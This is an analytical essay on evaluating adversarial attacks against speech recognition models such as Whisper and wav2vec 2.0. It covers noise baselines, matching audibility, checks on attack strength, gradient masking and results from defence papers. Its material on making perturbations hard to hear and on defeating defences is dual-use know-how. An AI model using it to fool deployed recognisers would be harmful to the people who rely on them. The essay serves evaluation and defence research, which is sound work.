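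Other studies have had avoidable design problems. In *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (Khare, Aralikatte and Mani, 2018), 27 participants told original from attacked clips correctly only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet when asked whether attacked clips had been altered, 27% said they could hear ticks. This figure is hard to interpret because participants weren't asked the same question about clean clips. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 colleagues and friends of the researchers listened through an embedded player that displayed the waveform, so they might have identified attacked clips by seeing a difference in the pauses.

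Online tests also don't control participants' headphones, volume or surroundings. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that claims of imperceptibility require tests in a soundproof room with controlled headphones. It therefore uses its own online study to support only the weaker claim that the clips sounded plausible.

According to SoS-VO's *Seeking a Way of Preventing Audio Models for AI Machine Learning*, Vadillo and Santana had 36 people evaluate perturbed audio. They conclude that perturbations are easy to detect even below the conventional distortion limit of −32 dB. In University of the Basque Country's *how to fool audio models for ai*, Vadillo says that different types of audio will probably need different metrics, and that finding a general one remains an open problem.

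### What authors call imperceptible

The labels that authors attach to SNRs are much less certain than the precise numbers make them seem. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* gives an approximate rule of thumb that noise goes unnoticed at 30 to 40 dB, but the results of Shah and colleagues don't fit it. Their degradation scores for white noise at 30 dB are well above the average for all distortions on DNSMOS and not far below it on PESQ, which would be odd if listeners couldn't hear the noise.

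Nafez and colleagues call their perturbations nearly imperceptible at a minimum SNR of 27 dB, and they give more evidence than most papers do. On about four hours of attacked Polish speech, the average STOI was 0.97 and the average PESQ was 3.0, on a scale that runs to about 4.5. They describe the result as a steady background hiss that may be faintly audible in pauses. STOI ignores silent frames, so the high score doesn't rule out audible hiss there. PESQ is a better guide, and a score of 3.0 means fair to good quality, so "nearly imperceptible" is generous. Both scores are computed, and a listening test might support or contradict the claim.

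They also measured how much the perturbation's energy varies from frame to frame. The standard deviation was only 5% of the mean, so the perturbation hardly follows the speech. In a recording with a background 45 dB below the speech, a perturbation 27 dB below the speech would be 18 dB above the background in every pause. White noise at the same level would be just as steady. Matching the SNR therefore probably comes close to matching audibility for an attack like this one, apart from any difference in spectrum, but it does not for an attack shaped by masking thresholds.

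A paper that reports an SNR should therefore also describe the perturbation. The perturbations in the psychoacoustic hiding study had SNRs of 18 to 22 dB, louder than those of Nafez and colleagues. But in one test with birdsong, listeners frequently rated the altered audio about as highly as the original.

### A matching procedure

The procedure starts from a level of audibility and works back to the size of each perturbation.

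1. Choose a measure and a target. The best target is a result from listeners, such as a d′ of 1 in a pair test, which corresponds to 76% correct answers. An automatic measure is cheaper and can be applied to every recording, for example a wideband PESQ of 3.5.
2. Scale the noise on each recording until it reaches the target. Writing Q for the measure, x for the clean recording, n for the noise and q for the target, this means finding the gain a for which

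$$Q(x,\; x + a\,n) = q$$

3. Run the attack at several budgets, for instance every 3 dB, and take the version closest to the target. Small adjustments to its volume can make up the rest. Turning a loud attack down by 10 dB is unfair to it, because the optimiser would have found a different perturbation for the smaller budget.
4. Transcribe both versions of every recording and calculate the WER. Report the SNRs as well.
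5. Play a sample of the matched recordings to listeners. If the noise is easier to hear than the attack, turn it down and repeat from the fourth step.

The second step is quick, because if the right gain lies within a 40 dB range, halving the range ten times finds it to within 0.04 dB. With DNSMOS, the target should be a fixed drop from the clean score, because a recording with a noisy background may already score below a fixed target before anything is added.

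The measure also has to change noticeably with level near the target. In Shah and colleagues' scores, the PESQ degradation of white noise rises by 27 points between 30 and 20 dB but by only 3 points between 10 and 0 dB, so a small error in PESQ at the loud end would shift the matched level by several decibels. STOI has the same problem at the quiet end, where nearly everything scores close to 1.

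An attack shaped to be masked by speech should be compared with noise shaped in the same way. The experimenter computes the masking threshold of the clean recording with the attack's own code. In each frame, they set the noise's magnitude at every frequency to the threshold plus a fixed number of decibels, then randomise the phases and rejoin the frames as for the phase-scrambled control. Changing this fixed number adjusts the noise's volume in the second step. The experimenter should measure the excess over the threshold again on the finished noise.

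Unlike that control, threshold-shaped noise uses all the masking that the speech provides, so at the same audibility it will often have more energy and be a harder baseline to beat.

Matching audibility instead of SNR can raise or lower an attack's excess error over noise, depending on the noise used. Suppose an attack raises the WER from 5% to 60% at an SNR of 20 dB, where white noise gives 9%. White noise might need an SNR of 32 dB to be as hard to hear as the attack, and its WER would then be close to the clean 5%. Noise shaped by the threshold might be as hard to hear at 18 dB and give 14%. The excess error would be 51 points at equal SNR, but with audibility matched it would be about 55 points over white noise and 46 over shaped noise. The 55-point figure includes a benefit from being hard to hear, which other sounds could also have. The 46-point figure removes most of that benefit,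 so it is the better estimate of what following the gradient contributes.

The measure used for matching should not be the one the attack was optimised against. An attack that minimises its excess over a masking threshold tends to put energy wherever the masking model underestimates what people can hear, such as just before the start of a word. It may then sound louder than random noise with the same score. PESQ is a reasonable second check for such an attack, but only a listening test can confirm the match.

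Each trial in the listening test should pair a clean recording with the same recording plus either the attack or the noise, in random order and without a waveform display. Some pairs should be identical, as 9 of the 30 were in the 2022 study of quality networks. With 20 listeners and 20 pairs per condition, each condition gets 400 answers. If listeners pick the clean recording about 75% of the time, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, and a difference of more than 6 points between attack and noise is unlikely to be chance. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because answers from the same person are not fully independent. A test of this size would be enough to catch a serious mismatch, but not a small one.

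## What a margin over noise shows

Suppose an attack causes a clearly higher WER than random noise with the same peak, energy, spectrum and loudness over time, on the same recordings. Only the exact waveform and how it lines up with the speech and the model's gradient can explain the margin, so the perturbation's direction matters. If the noise matches the attack only in size, the spectrum could also explain the margin.

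Papers often draw further conclusions from such a comparison, for example that one recogniser is more vulnerable than another or that tolerance of noise gives no protection against attacks. The margin alone is not enough evidence for these conclusions.

### Loud noise and quiet attacks on Whisper

The main example is *There is more than one kind of robustness*, a 2022 paper that tested nine Whisper models and a SpeechBrain model on 75 LibriSpeech recordings. It used white noise as loud as the speech and a 200-step PGD attack with an energy budget. The paper came out soon after OpenAI released Whisper, so it doesn't cover the newer versions OpenAI has released since.

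The last column below estimates the equal-error gap, which is how many decibels louder the noise must be than the attack to cause the same WER. The estimate assumes that the attack's WER changes with SNR at the same rate as between its two measured levels.

| WER (%) | Noise, 0 dB | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB | Estimated gap (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 89.1 | 63.2 | 75.9 | 30 |
| Whisper base.en | 64.7 | 81.7 | 92.8 | 48 |
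| Whisper small.en | 46.1 | 53.9 | 67.2 | 43 |
| Whisper small | 52.0 | 61.5 | 75.4 | 43 |
| Whisper medium.en | 40.3 | 39.3 | 52.9 | 40 |
| Whisper medium | 36.5 | 38.9 | 49.5 | 41 |
| Whisper large | 32.6 | 34.1 | 45.3 | 41 |

For the medium and large models, the attack does about as much damage as noise with 10,000 times its energy. The small differences between the noise and 40 dB columns mean little with 75 recordings. If the WER has a standard deviation of about 30 points across recordings, the standard error of each average is about 3.5 points.

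The extreme gaps are less certain than those near 40 dB because the paper lists the louder attack level as 35 dB in its table but 30 dB in its description of the settings. If 30 dB is right, the SpeechBrain gap falls to about 20 dB and the base.en gap rises to about 55 dB, while the medium and large models stay near 40 dB.

Most of the Whisper gaps are close to the corrected first-order prediction of 38 dB. However, the prediction depends only on the number of samples, so it is the same for every model tested on these recordings, while the estimated gaps differ by 18 dB. The gap must therefore also depend on the model, possibly on how well it handles masking, which the prediction leaves out.

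The paper has no noise result at 35 or 40 dB, so its results only set an upper limit on the excess error. The large model has a clean WER of 1.6%, so its excess error at 40 dB is at most 32.5 points, assuming that noise does not improve its transcripts. The true figure is probably close to that, since white noise at 40 dB is unlikely to add many errors. Transcribing the 75 recordings once more, with noise at 40 dB, would have given the actual figure.

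Newer work has not yet filled this gap for recent Whisper models. Nafez and colleagues attacked Whisper-large-v3-turbo at a minimum SNR of 27 dB and raised its WER on Polish from 13.4% to 128.0%, so this later version is still vulnerable. But their main results compare the attack only with clean speech.

### Doubtful SNRs for the peak-bounded attacks

The Whisper study also ran PGD under peak bounds of 0.005 and 0.0015, and reports average SNRs of 38 and 49 dB. Taken at face value, the second figure would make the equal-error gap much larger, above 49 dB, because that attack raised the large model's WER to 38.8%, more than noise at 0 dB did.

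Both SNRs look too high. For speech with an RMS value of 0.06, a perturbation with every sample at a peak bound of 0.0015 has an SNR of 32 dB, and one with samples spread evenly within the bound has an SNR of about 37 dB. To reach 49 dB, the perturbation's RMS value would have to be only 14% of the bound. This is unlikely after 200 steps of PGD, which usually pushes many samples to the bound.

The WERs also suggest that the "49 dB" attack's perturbations were larger than that figure implies. On all ten models, the attack caused a higher WER than the energy-limited attack at 40 dB, although the 40 dB budget would also have allowed any perturbation at 49 dB. Its WERs were within 7 points of the energy-limited attack's at 35 dB, which is about the level the arithmetic predicts for its real size. The other possible explanation is that the energy-limited attack was very poorly optimised.

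A likely explanation is that these SNRs are ratios of peak amplitudes. The bounds of 0.005 and 0.0015 give 38 and 49 dB if the speech has an ordinary peak of about 0.4. The paper also equates a bound of 0.1 with 15 dB, which fits a peak of 0.56. But the paper defines SNR by energy, so readers should rely on the energy-limited results and treat the other two figures as unverified.

### The margin also measures tolerance of noise

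The SpeechBrain model and the multilingual Whisper small are about equally vulnerable to PGD, but noise degrades SpeechBrain much more. PGD therefore has a much larger equal-error gap on Whisper small, although it does no more damage there.

This conclusion doesn't depend on the extrapolation in the table. The attack brings both models to a WER of about 75% at 35 dB, so the difference between their gaps comes entirely from how much noise each model needs to reach that WER. SpeechBrain's WER is already above 75% at 0 dB, so it needs quieter noise than at 0 dB and its gap is below 35 dB. Whisper small needs louder noise than at 0 dB, so its gap is above 35 dB.

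In symbols, let s_attack(w) and s_noise(w) be the SNRs at which the attack and the noise cause a WER of w. The equal-error gap is

$$G(w) = s_{\text{attack}}(w) - s_{\text{noise}}(w)$$

A large gap can mean that the attack works at a high SNR, that the model tolerates loud noise, or both. The noise term cancels out in a comparison of two attacks on the same model and recordings, but it does not cancel in a comparison of two models, which therefore needs to report the attack SNR and the noise SNR separately.

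The excess error has the same weakness, but mainly at louder budgets. If noise at 40 dB is harmless to both models, the attack's excess error is about 60 points on each, which correctly shows that they are equally vulnerable. But if a louder attack drives both models to 100% WER, while noise of the same size causes 80% on one and 35% on the other, the excess errors are 20 and 65 points, and the model that handles noise better looks more vulnerable. Similarly, when Żelasko and colleagues trained their Espresso model on noise, its excess error rose slightly even though its WER under attack fell.

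### White noise is a mild opponent

*Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* compares attacks with several ordinary sounds on 918 LibriSpeech recordings. The comparison is from 2026 but uses older models, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0. The table shows how much each sound raised WavLM's WER, in percentage points. One PGD attack maximises the CTC loss, and the other maximises the change in the encoder's final layer.

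| Rise in WER (points) | 0 dB | 10 dB | 20 dB | 30 dB | 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, encoder output | 94 | 83 | 47 | 14 | 4 |
| PGD, CTC loss | 84 | 46 | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| Second talker | 100 | 46 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Babble | 72 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian noise | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The noise in the Gaussian row is too quiet at the two loudest levels, 0 and 10 dB SNR. The experimenters generated it with a standard deviation of 0.01 and turned it down when it was too loud, but never turned it up. For speech with an RMS value of 0.06, the SNR therefore never falls below about 16 dB, which explains why the figures at 0 and 10 dB are the same. Subtracting the Gaussian row would exaggerate the attack's margin over noise at those levels.

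At 20 dB, the match should hold for speech of ordinary loudness. The encoder attack causes 46 points more error than Gaussian noise, and the CTC attack causes 19 points more. These margins drop to 37 and 10 points when the baseline is a second talker. At 10 dB, the CTC attack causes no more error than the second talker, and at 0 dB it causes less.

A second voice probably does so much damage because the recogniser transcribes some of its words. Its structure makes it a poor control for the direction of the perturbation, but unlike white noise, it can help test whether an attack is worse than anything a user would normally encounter. The comparison for that claim should include speech, babble and other everyday sounds at the same SNR.

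The wav2vec 2.0 results are harder to use. At every level, all three ordinary sounds raise its WER by exactly as much as they raise WavLM's. This is unlikely for two separately trained models, so one set of results may have been copied by mistake. The attack results are also inconsistent. In one table, the CTC attack at 20 dB raises the average WER of wav2vec 2.0 by 5 points. In another, the same attack raises the WER by at least 20 points on 78% of recordings, which would put the average rise at roughly 16 points or more. The two attacks' labels may be swapped in one of the tables.

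### Are the two kinds of robustness linked?

In image recognition, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) argues that small adversarial perturbations need no special explanation, because any model that makes some errors in noise must also make errors on inputs close to clean ones. It finds that adversarial perturbations appear at roughly the distance that a linear model would predict from the error rate under Gaussian noise.

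The linear case shows how the link works. Let r be the distance from an input to a flat boundary between the right answer and a wrong one. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per sample moves the input towards or away from the boundary by an amount that also has standard deviation σ. With z as defined for the listening tests, an error rate of μ under this noise means that

$$r = \sigma\, z(1-\mu)$$

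The typical norm of the noise is σ√d, which is √d / z(1−μ) times the distance r. For ten seconds of sound and an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33, so the noise norm is about 172 times r, a ratio of 45 dB. In such a model, lowering the error rate under noise means moving the boundary further away, so an attacker also needs a larger perturbation. The paper confirms for images that adversarial training also helps against Gaussian noise, and that training on Gaussian noise also helps against adversarial perturbations.

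The image experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues seems to contradict this, since training on noise with the same peak as the attack gave almost no protection. But in a linear model, noise that quiet rarely comes near the boundary, so training on it barely moves the boundary. Training on noise is likely to help only if the noise is loud enough to cause errors, which may explain the different results.

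The Whisper study concludes that, for speech, robustness to noise does not carry over to attacks. Its comparison of SpeechBrain and Whisper small supports this at the levels tested, but it doesn't refute the linear argument. A flat boundary cannot give an error rate above 50%, because random noise moves the input away from it half the time. Both models exceed 50% under noise at 0 dB, so the argument doesn't apply there. A fair test would use quieter noise that causes only a few errors and check whether the two models still differ widely.

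The nine Whisper models rank in the same order by WER under noise at 0 dB as by WER under PGD at 40 dB, except that base and base.en swap places. The rank correlation is 0.98, where 1 means identical orders. Larger models do better on both tests, so model size may explain the agreement, and noise tolerance itself may give no protection against the attack.

In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) tested the link by changing the training data. They trained four types of recogniser under three conditions: clean speech, speech with speed changes, and speech with speed changes, background noise and reverberation. They then ran Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack on 300 recordings per model. The table compares training on clean speech with training on speech with all three changes.

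| Without → with augmentation | WER on noisy speech (%) | Attack success (%) | Segmental SNR of attack (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2seq 1 | 19.5 → 11.5 | 88.3 → 74.0 | 9.3 → 6.7 |
| Seq2seq 2 | 21.1 → 14.4 | 98.3 → 96.0 | 19.4 → 15.9 |
| Transformer | 19.9 → 18.9 | 100 → 100 | 28.9 → 27.6 |
| Wav2vec | 5.4 → 5.1 | 100 → 100 | 18.5 → 18.3 |

The two seq2seq models became much better at transcribing noisy speech, and the attack on them needed perturbations about 3 dB louder. The other two models changed little on either measure. This pattern supports a link between robustness to noise and robustness to the attack, but only a modest one, since the attack still succeeded on at least 74% of recordings.

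It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from noise, because the augmented training data included reverberation and speed changes as well. For the wav2vec model, speed changes alone lowered the attack's segmental SNR from 18.5 to 14.1 dB, the largest change in the experiment, while the WER on noisy speech barely changed. Pizzi and colleagues suggest that more varied training data may explain part of the gains. They recommend noise augmentation as a standard part of training. This is reasonable for its effect on noisy speech, but only the seq2seq results support it as a defence.

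Comparing different families of models gives the opposite result. Shah and colleagues ranked the recognisers in their benchmark under both white noise and PGD, but over different SNR ranges. Lower figures are better in both columns below. The noise column is adjusted for sound quality, so only the ranks can be compared across columns.

| English model | White noise (adjusted rise in WER) | PGD (rise in WER, points) |
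|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 1.6 | 69.1 |
| Canary 1B | 2.7 | 61.7 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 2.9 | 53.6 |
| Whisper medium | 3.3 | 56.6 |
| Whisper base | 9.6 | 88.5 |
| HuBERT XL | 16.2 | 36.8 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 26.0 | 31.1 |

Parakeet and Canary, both from Nvidia, are among the best models under noise but do badly under attack, while Wav2Vec 2.0 large shows the opposite pattern. Across the nine English models in the main results, the rank correlation between robustness to noise and robustness to attack is about −0.6. This is weak evidence that tolerance of noise makes a model easier to attack, because the nine models come from only a few families. It is better evidence that a noise test cannot replace an attack when choosing between different kinds of model.

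The advantage of Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT may also be partly an artefact of the attack. Shah and colleagues maximise each model's training loss, which for these two is the CTC loss. On WavLM, which also decodes with CTC, attacking the encoder's output did more than twice as much damage at 20 dB as attacking the CTC loss. If the same is true of Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT, a better attack would reduce or remove their advantage.

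These results suggest that robustness to noise and robustness to attacks are linked among similar models, but not reliably across different ones. How well a noise test can substitute for an attack depends on how similar the models are, so both tests should be run when the models differ.

### Transfer and universal attacks need the baseline most

As with the digit classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues, a noise baseline is most useful when an attack's effect is small. Transfer and universal attacks usually have smaller effects than attacks made for one model and one recording, so noise can account for a larger share of the effect.

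The first-order model shows how a transfer attack can shrink to the level of noise. Suppose that the attacker follows the gradient of one model and applies the perturbation to another, and that θ is the angle between the two gradients. Relative to typical random noise of the same energy, the attack's advantage on the second model is

$$20\log_{10}\left(\sqrt{d}\,\cos\theta\right)$$

For ten seconds of sound, √d is 400. A cosine of 0.05 with the second model's gradient gives the attack a 26 dB advantage over noise, although the attack has only 5% of the effect on the loss that following that gradient would have. At a cosine of 0.0025, the advantage is 0 dB, and the perturbation changes the loss no more than typical noise does. A modest rise in WER on the second model could occur in either case, and only a noise baseline on that model can distinguish them. Neekhara and colleagues did not run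 this baseline when they tested transfer to WaveNet.

Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) found in *SpeechGuard* that random noise was more effective than transferred adversarial perturbations against one speech language model.

A noise baseline matters more when a model is defended, because the attack has a smaller effect. Nafez and colleagues trained recognisers to resist perturbations computed on the public models they were built from. On average, the transferred attack raised WER by 76 points for ordinary fine-tuned models but by only 9 points for models with the full defence, from 18.9% to 27.8%. Noise at 27 dB could hardly explain a 76-point rise, but it might explain a noticeable part of a 9-point rise. Without a noise result at the same level, readers can't tell whether the 9-point rise comes from the attack's direction or from sensitivity to any perturbation of that size.

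In a second attack in the same study, the attacker trains a substitute model with the same defence and computes the perturbations on that model. When the defence trained only on perturbations from the public model, Whisper-medium had a WER of 22.4% on Polish under the original transfer attack and 57.6% under the substitute attack, with the same limit on perturbation size. The model had learned to resist some directions much better than others, so a low WER under one transferred attack is not evidence of general robustness.

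The universal attack in the Whisper study has no noise baseline either. It adds the same 30-second perturbation to every recording, at an SNR of almost 40 dB, to make Whisper medium detect the language as Serbian. The WER rose by 20 to 40 points. Noise at 40 dB would probably do little on clear recordings, but the study used Common Voice, where recordings are often less clear and some of the languages were rare in Whisper's training data. An experimenter could add noise at the same SNR and count how often the detected language changes. They could also tell Whisper the correct language before it transcribes the attacked recordings. If most of the errors then disappeared, the attack would be working through the language detector, which a margin over noise alone cannot show.

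Shah and colleagues report rises of 2.7 to 16.6 points for universal attacks on the nine English models. The largest is on Wav2Vec 2.0 large, which is also the model most sensitive to white noise, so part of the rise could be sensitivity to any added sound. Their procedure makes this more likely because it scales every perturbation to the chosen SNR even if the optimisation has failed, and a failed perturbation would be little more than arbitrary noise at that SNR. Shah and colleagues infer from the low figures for small Whisper models that universal perturbations generalise less well across recordings on those models. Poor optimisation would also produce low figures, and a noise baseline at the same SNRs would show whether the perturbations had any more effect than noise.

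## Comparing the attack with stronger attacks

An attack that does no more damage than random noise has gained nothing from its optimisation. Even an attack that beats noise may be far weaker than the strongest perturbation the budget allows. In the first-order model, the best perturbation for ten seconds of sound has a 52 dB advantage over noise. An attack that raises the loss only a tenth as much still has a 32 dB advantage, so it would easily pass a noise baseline.

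This happened in Żelasko and colleagues' experiments on Espresso. At a peak bound of 0.01, seven steps of PGD gave a WER of 22.6%, 10.7 points more than Gaussian noise of about the same size. At the same bound, a single step of the fast gradient sign method gave 65.3%, 53.4 points more than the noise. By that result, noise accounts for about an eighth of the damage, compared with the two fifths suggested by the PGD result.

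A weak attack is a bigger problem when researchers use it to test a defence, because the less damage the attack does, the better the defence looks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, mostly by designing a new attack for each. They got past all thirteen, although the researchers who proposed the defences had also tried to adapt their attacks to them.

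### Checks on an attack's strength

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) collects checks that can expose a weak attack. The paper is mainly about image classifiers, and it warns that passing every check doesn't prove an evaluation sound. Most of the checks follow from the principle that an attacker with more options should do at least as much damage as one with fewer.

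Running an attack for more steps should not reduce the damage, since the attacker can keep the best perturbation found so far. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack improves. If it does, the shorter run had not converged. In speech recognition, it helps to plot both the loss and the WER against the number of steps, because the attack optimises the loss, and the WER can fall while the loss rises.

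Iterative attacks should also beat single-step ones. The image defence Sabre failed this check in its original evaluation. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), 100 steps of PGD did less damage than one step of the fast gradient sign method. Espresso also fails it unless trained without label smoothing, a training method that rewards the model for giving a little probability to wrong answers.

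| WER (%) at a peak bound of 0.01 | Single step | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Espresso with label smoothing | 65.3 | 22.6 |
| Espresso without label smoothing | 22.2 | 58.6 |

Label smoothing seems to have disrupted the PGD attack without making the model more robust. It looks like an excellent defence under PGD alone. But when each model is scored by the higher of its two figures, the model with label smoothing does slightly worse, at 65.3% against 58.6%.

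The failed check has two other possible explanations. The first is that the single-step perturbation can have more energy, because the single step moves every sample to the bound while seven PGD steps may leave some short of it. This can't explain much of the gap, though, since noise of similar energy gave a WER of only 11.9%. The second is that both attacks aimed at a randomly chosen sentence, while the table gives the WER against the true text. PGD may have come closer to the target sentence while raising the WER less.

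A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so it should never reduce the damage. Small drops near the maximum are common, such as the fall from 89.1% to 88.2% in the universal attack of Neekhara and colleagues. Above 100%, the WER can also drop because the model inserts fewer words. A clear drop at a lower WER means the optimiser has missed a stronger perturbation. The attacker can fix this by starting from the perturbation found at the smaller budget.

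An attack with a large enough budget should destroy recognition. In image recognition, it can turn any picture plain grey. In speech, the perturbation δ = −x cancels the recording and leaves silence. This perturbation has an SNR of 0 dB, and an empty transcript has a WER of 100%, so an attack with an energy budget of 0 dB should reach about 100% on any recogniser. White noise at 0 dB gave Whisper large a WER of only 32.6%, so an attack that reached 60% would beat noise by 27 points and still be obviously flawed.

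Attacks that use the gradient should beat those that don't. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least one attack that needs only the model's output probabilities and one that needs only its final output, the transcript. Random noise is the simplest gradient-free attack, and they recommend at least 10,000 draws per example. If any draw does more damage to a recording than the gradient attack does, the gradient attack has missed a better perturbation for that recording.

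Averages can hide such cases, so the comparison should cover each recording separately. The results of several attacks can then give a combined WER. If E(i, a) is the number of errors on recording i under attack a, and N(i) is the number of words in its reference, then

$$\text{WER}_{\text{worst}} = \frac{\sum_i \max_a E(i,a)}{\sum_i N(i)}$$

This figure is at least as high as the WER of any single attack. Using it also makes it harder to choose the attack under which each model looks best.

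### Hidden and misleading gradients

Several of these checks often fail together because of gradient masking. This means that damaging perturbations exist, but the gradient does not lead towards them. A one-dimensional example shows how little it takes. Suppose that the loss rises steadily with the size t of the perturbation, apart from a small ripple:

$$L(t) = t + 0.02\,\sin(100t)$$

The ripple is tiny, but the slope, 1 + 2 cos(100t), is negative for a third of all values of t. An attack that starts at zero and takes very small steps uphill gets stuck at the first peak, where t is about 0.02 and the loss is about 0.04, even with more steps or a larger budget. A single step to t = 1 jumps over the ripples and reaches a loss of 0.99.

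In this example, trying random values of t between 0 and 1 would also beat the stuck attack. But random noise is so ineffective on a recording with 160,000 samples that even a stuck attack may beat it. A single-step attack, or a perturbation transferred from a similar undefended model, is therefore more likely than noise to reveal that an attack is stuck.

Speech defences can mask gradients even when their designers do not intend it. Rounding the samples to fewer levels makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, and adding random noise gives a different gradient on every run. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* tests a defence that adds noise and then removes some of it with a speech enhancer that blocks the gradient. Its attacks run the enhancer normally but compute the gradient as if the enhancer left the sound unchanged. They also average 16 gradients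 at each step, so the perturbation does not depend on a single draw of the noise. Carlini and colleagues also recommend attacking the defence with its randomness held fixed. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault unrelated to the randomness.

Żelasko and colleagues measured how much this kind of adaptation matters. One of their defences rebuilds all audio with a vocoder before DeepSpeech 2 transcribes it. PGD with a peak bound of 0.01 gave a WER of 32.1% when it did not account for the vocoder and 76.7% when it used the gradient of the whole system. On clean speech, the defended system had a WER of 17.0%, which rose to 20.2% when they added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 as an extra defence. If that is a fair noise baseline, the unadapted attack raised WER 11.9 points above it, compared with 56.5 points for the adapted attack.

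### *TransferBreaker*: eight attacks at one budget

*TransferBreaker* (Nafez et al., October 2026) has one of the fullest recent comparisons of attacks on speech recognisers. It proposes a way to defend private models fine-tuned from public ones against attackers who have only the public model.

The defence trains the private model on clean and attacked recordings. At each training step, it picks one of two kinds of perturbation with equal probability. One comes from PGD on the public model. The other follows a mixture of the two models' gradients, which starts almost entirely with the public model's and ends with equal weights. Writing L for the loss, h for the private model's internal representation and h₀ for the public model's, the training minimises

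$$L(x) + 4\,L(x+\delta) + 2.5\;\text{mean}\left[\left(h(x+\delta) - h_0(x)\right)^2\right]$$

The last term keeps the representation of attacked speech close to the public model's representation of the same speech without the attack.

The main results come from A-PGD, the paper's own variant of PGD. It takes 50 steps, each partly following the direction of earlier ones, and halves the step size after ten steps without progress. The defence trains on a ten-step version of much the same attack. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a defence only with the attack used in training tends to overestimate its robustness, so the seven other attacks in the appendix are important.

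Three of the seven attacks are standard. PGD1000 runs plain PGD for 1,000 steps. Carlini and Wagner's attack, made untargeted here, balances the loss against the perturbation's energy. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that became popular partly in response to the 2019 checklist, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Two of the four need a fixed list of classes, so Nafez and colleagues kept only PGD with an adaptive step size and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradient.

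The remaining four attacks are designed to improve transfer. SAGO concentrates the perturbation on stretches with speech, and ILAP amplifies the change in one of the model's internal layers. M-DI² and APGD+DI apply a mild random change, such as a time shift or a filter, to the audio at every step so that the perturbation doesn't depend too closely on one version of the input.

All eight attacks had the same minimum SNR of 27 dB on each recording. The table shows the WER of the defended models, including MMS, a CTC model that covers more than 1,000 languages.

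| WER (%) | Polish, Whisper-medium | Polish, Wav2Vec 2.0 | Polish, MMS | Portuguese, Whisper-medium | Portuguese, Wav2Vec 2.0 | Portuguese, MMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.0 | 16.8 | 10.7 | 15.1 | 23.9 | 16.4 |
| A-PGD | 24.2 | 24.8 | 17.2 | 21.7 | 32.7 | 23.1 |
| PGD1000 | 22.5 | 23.8 | 17.0 | 25.3 | 32.6 | 23.5 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 23.5 | 23.2 | 16.5 | 23.7 | 29.4 | 22.9 |
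| AutoAttack (two parts) | 22.7 | 22.8 | 16.3 | 21.4 | 28.7 | 22.5 |
| SAGO | 25.0 | 25.4 | 17.8 | 23.6 | 33.1 | 24.9 |
| M-DI² | 25.3 | 25.7 | 18.0 | 24.0 | 33.3 | 24.0 |
| ILAP | 23.6 | 24.1 | 16.9 | 22.1 | 31.2 | 22.6 |
| APGD+DI | 26.0 | 26.3 | 18.6 | 24.9 | 34.3 | 25.7 |

APGD+DI did the most damage in five of the six columns and PGD1000 in the other. The main results, which use A-PGD, therefore understate the damage to these models by 1.4 to 3.6 points. This gap is small compared with the WER of 84% or more that A-PGD caused on ordinary fine-tuned versions of the same models, which supports the paper's claim that A-PGD was not a conveniently weak choice. But the gap is sizeable relative to the attack's effect on defended models, where A-PGD raised the WER by an average of 8.1 points over clean speech and APGD+DI raised it by 10.2.

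The paper gives no error bars, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. APGD+DI's lead over A-PGD is more convincing because it appears in all six columns and is at least 1.4 points in each.

AutoAttack did less damage than A-PGD in every column, which is odd because one of its two parts is very similar to A-PGD and it keeps the more damaging result for each recording. One explanation is that it fits the public model too closely. An attacker without access to the private model has to choose perturbations by their effect on the public one, and those perturbations may not work as well on the private model. The paper does not give the WER of all these attacks on the public models, so readers can't tell whether AutoAttack and PGD1000 were poorly optimised or transferred badly.

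Nafez and colleagues say that all the attacks have equal energy, but they limit only the peak amplitude, so only perturbations that fill that limit have equal energy. The Carlini and Wagner attack penalises energy, and SAGO largely avoids the pauses. If a fifth of a recording is silent, an attack that doesn't perturb the silence has about 1 dB less energy than one that fills the limit throughout. Listing the SNR that each attack achieved would show whether this difference matters.

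### Access to the model matters more than the algorithm

Nafez and colleagues also ran A-PGD with gradients from models increasingly close to the private one, including substitutes that the attacker trains with the same defence.

| Source of the gradients, WER (%) | Polish, Whisper-medium | Polish, Wav2Vec 2.0 | Portuguese, Whisper-medium | Portuguese, Wav2Vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 24.2 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 32.7 |
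| Substitute trained on other data | 44.1 | 40.7 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Substitute trained on the same data | 48.6 | 45.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 |
| Private model itself | 57.5 | 54.5 | 58.3 | 61.0 |

Attacks with more access do more damage in every column, as expected. Using gradients from the private model adds 28 to 37 points, many times more than changing the algorithm does.

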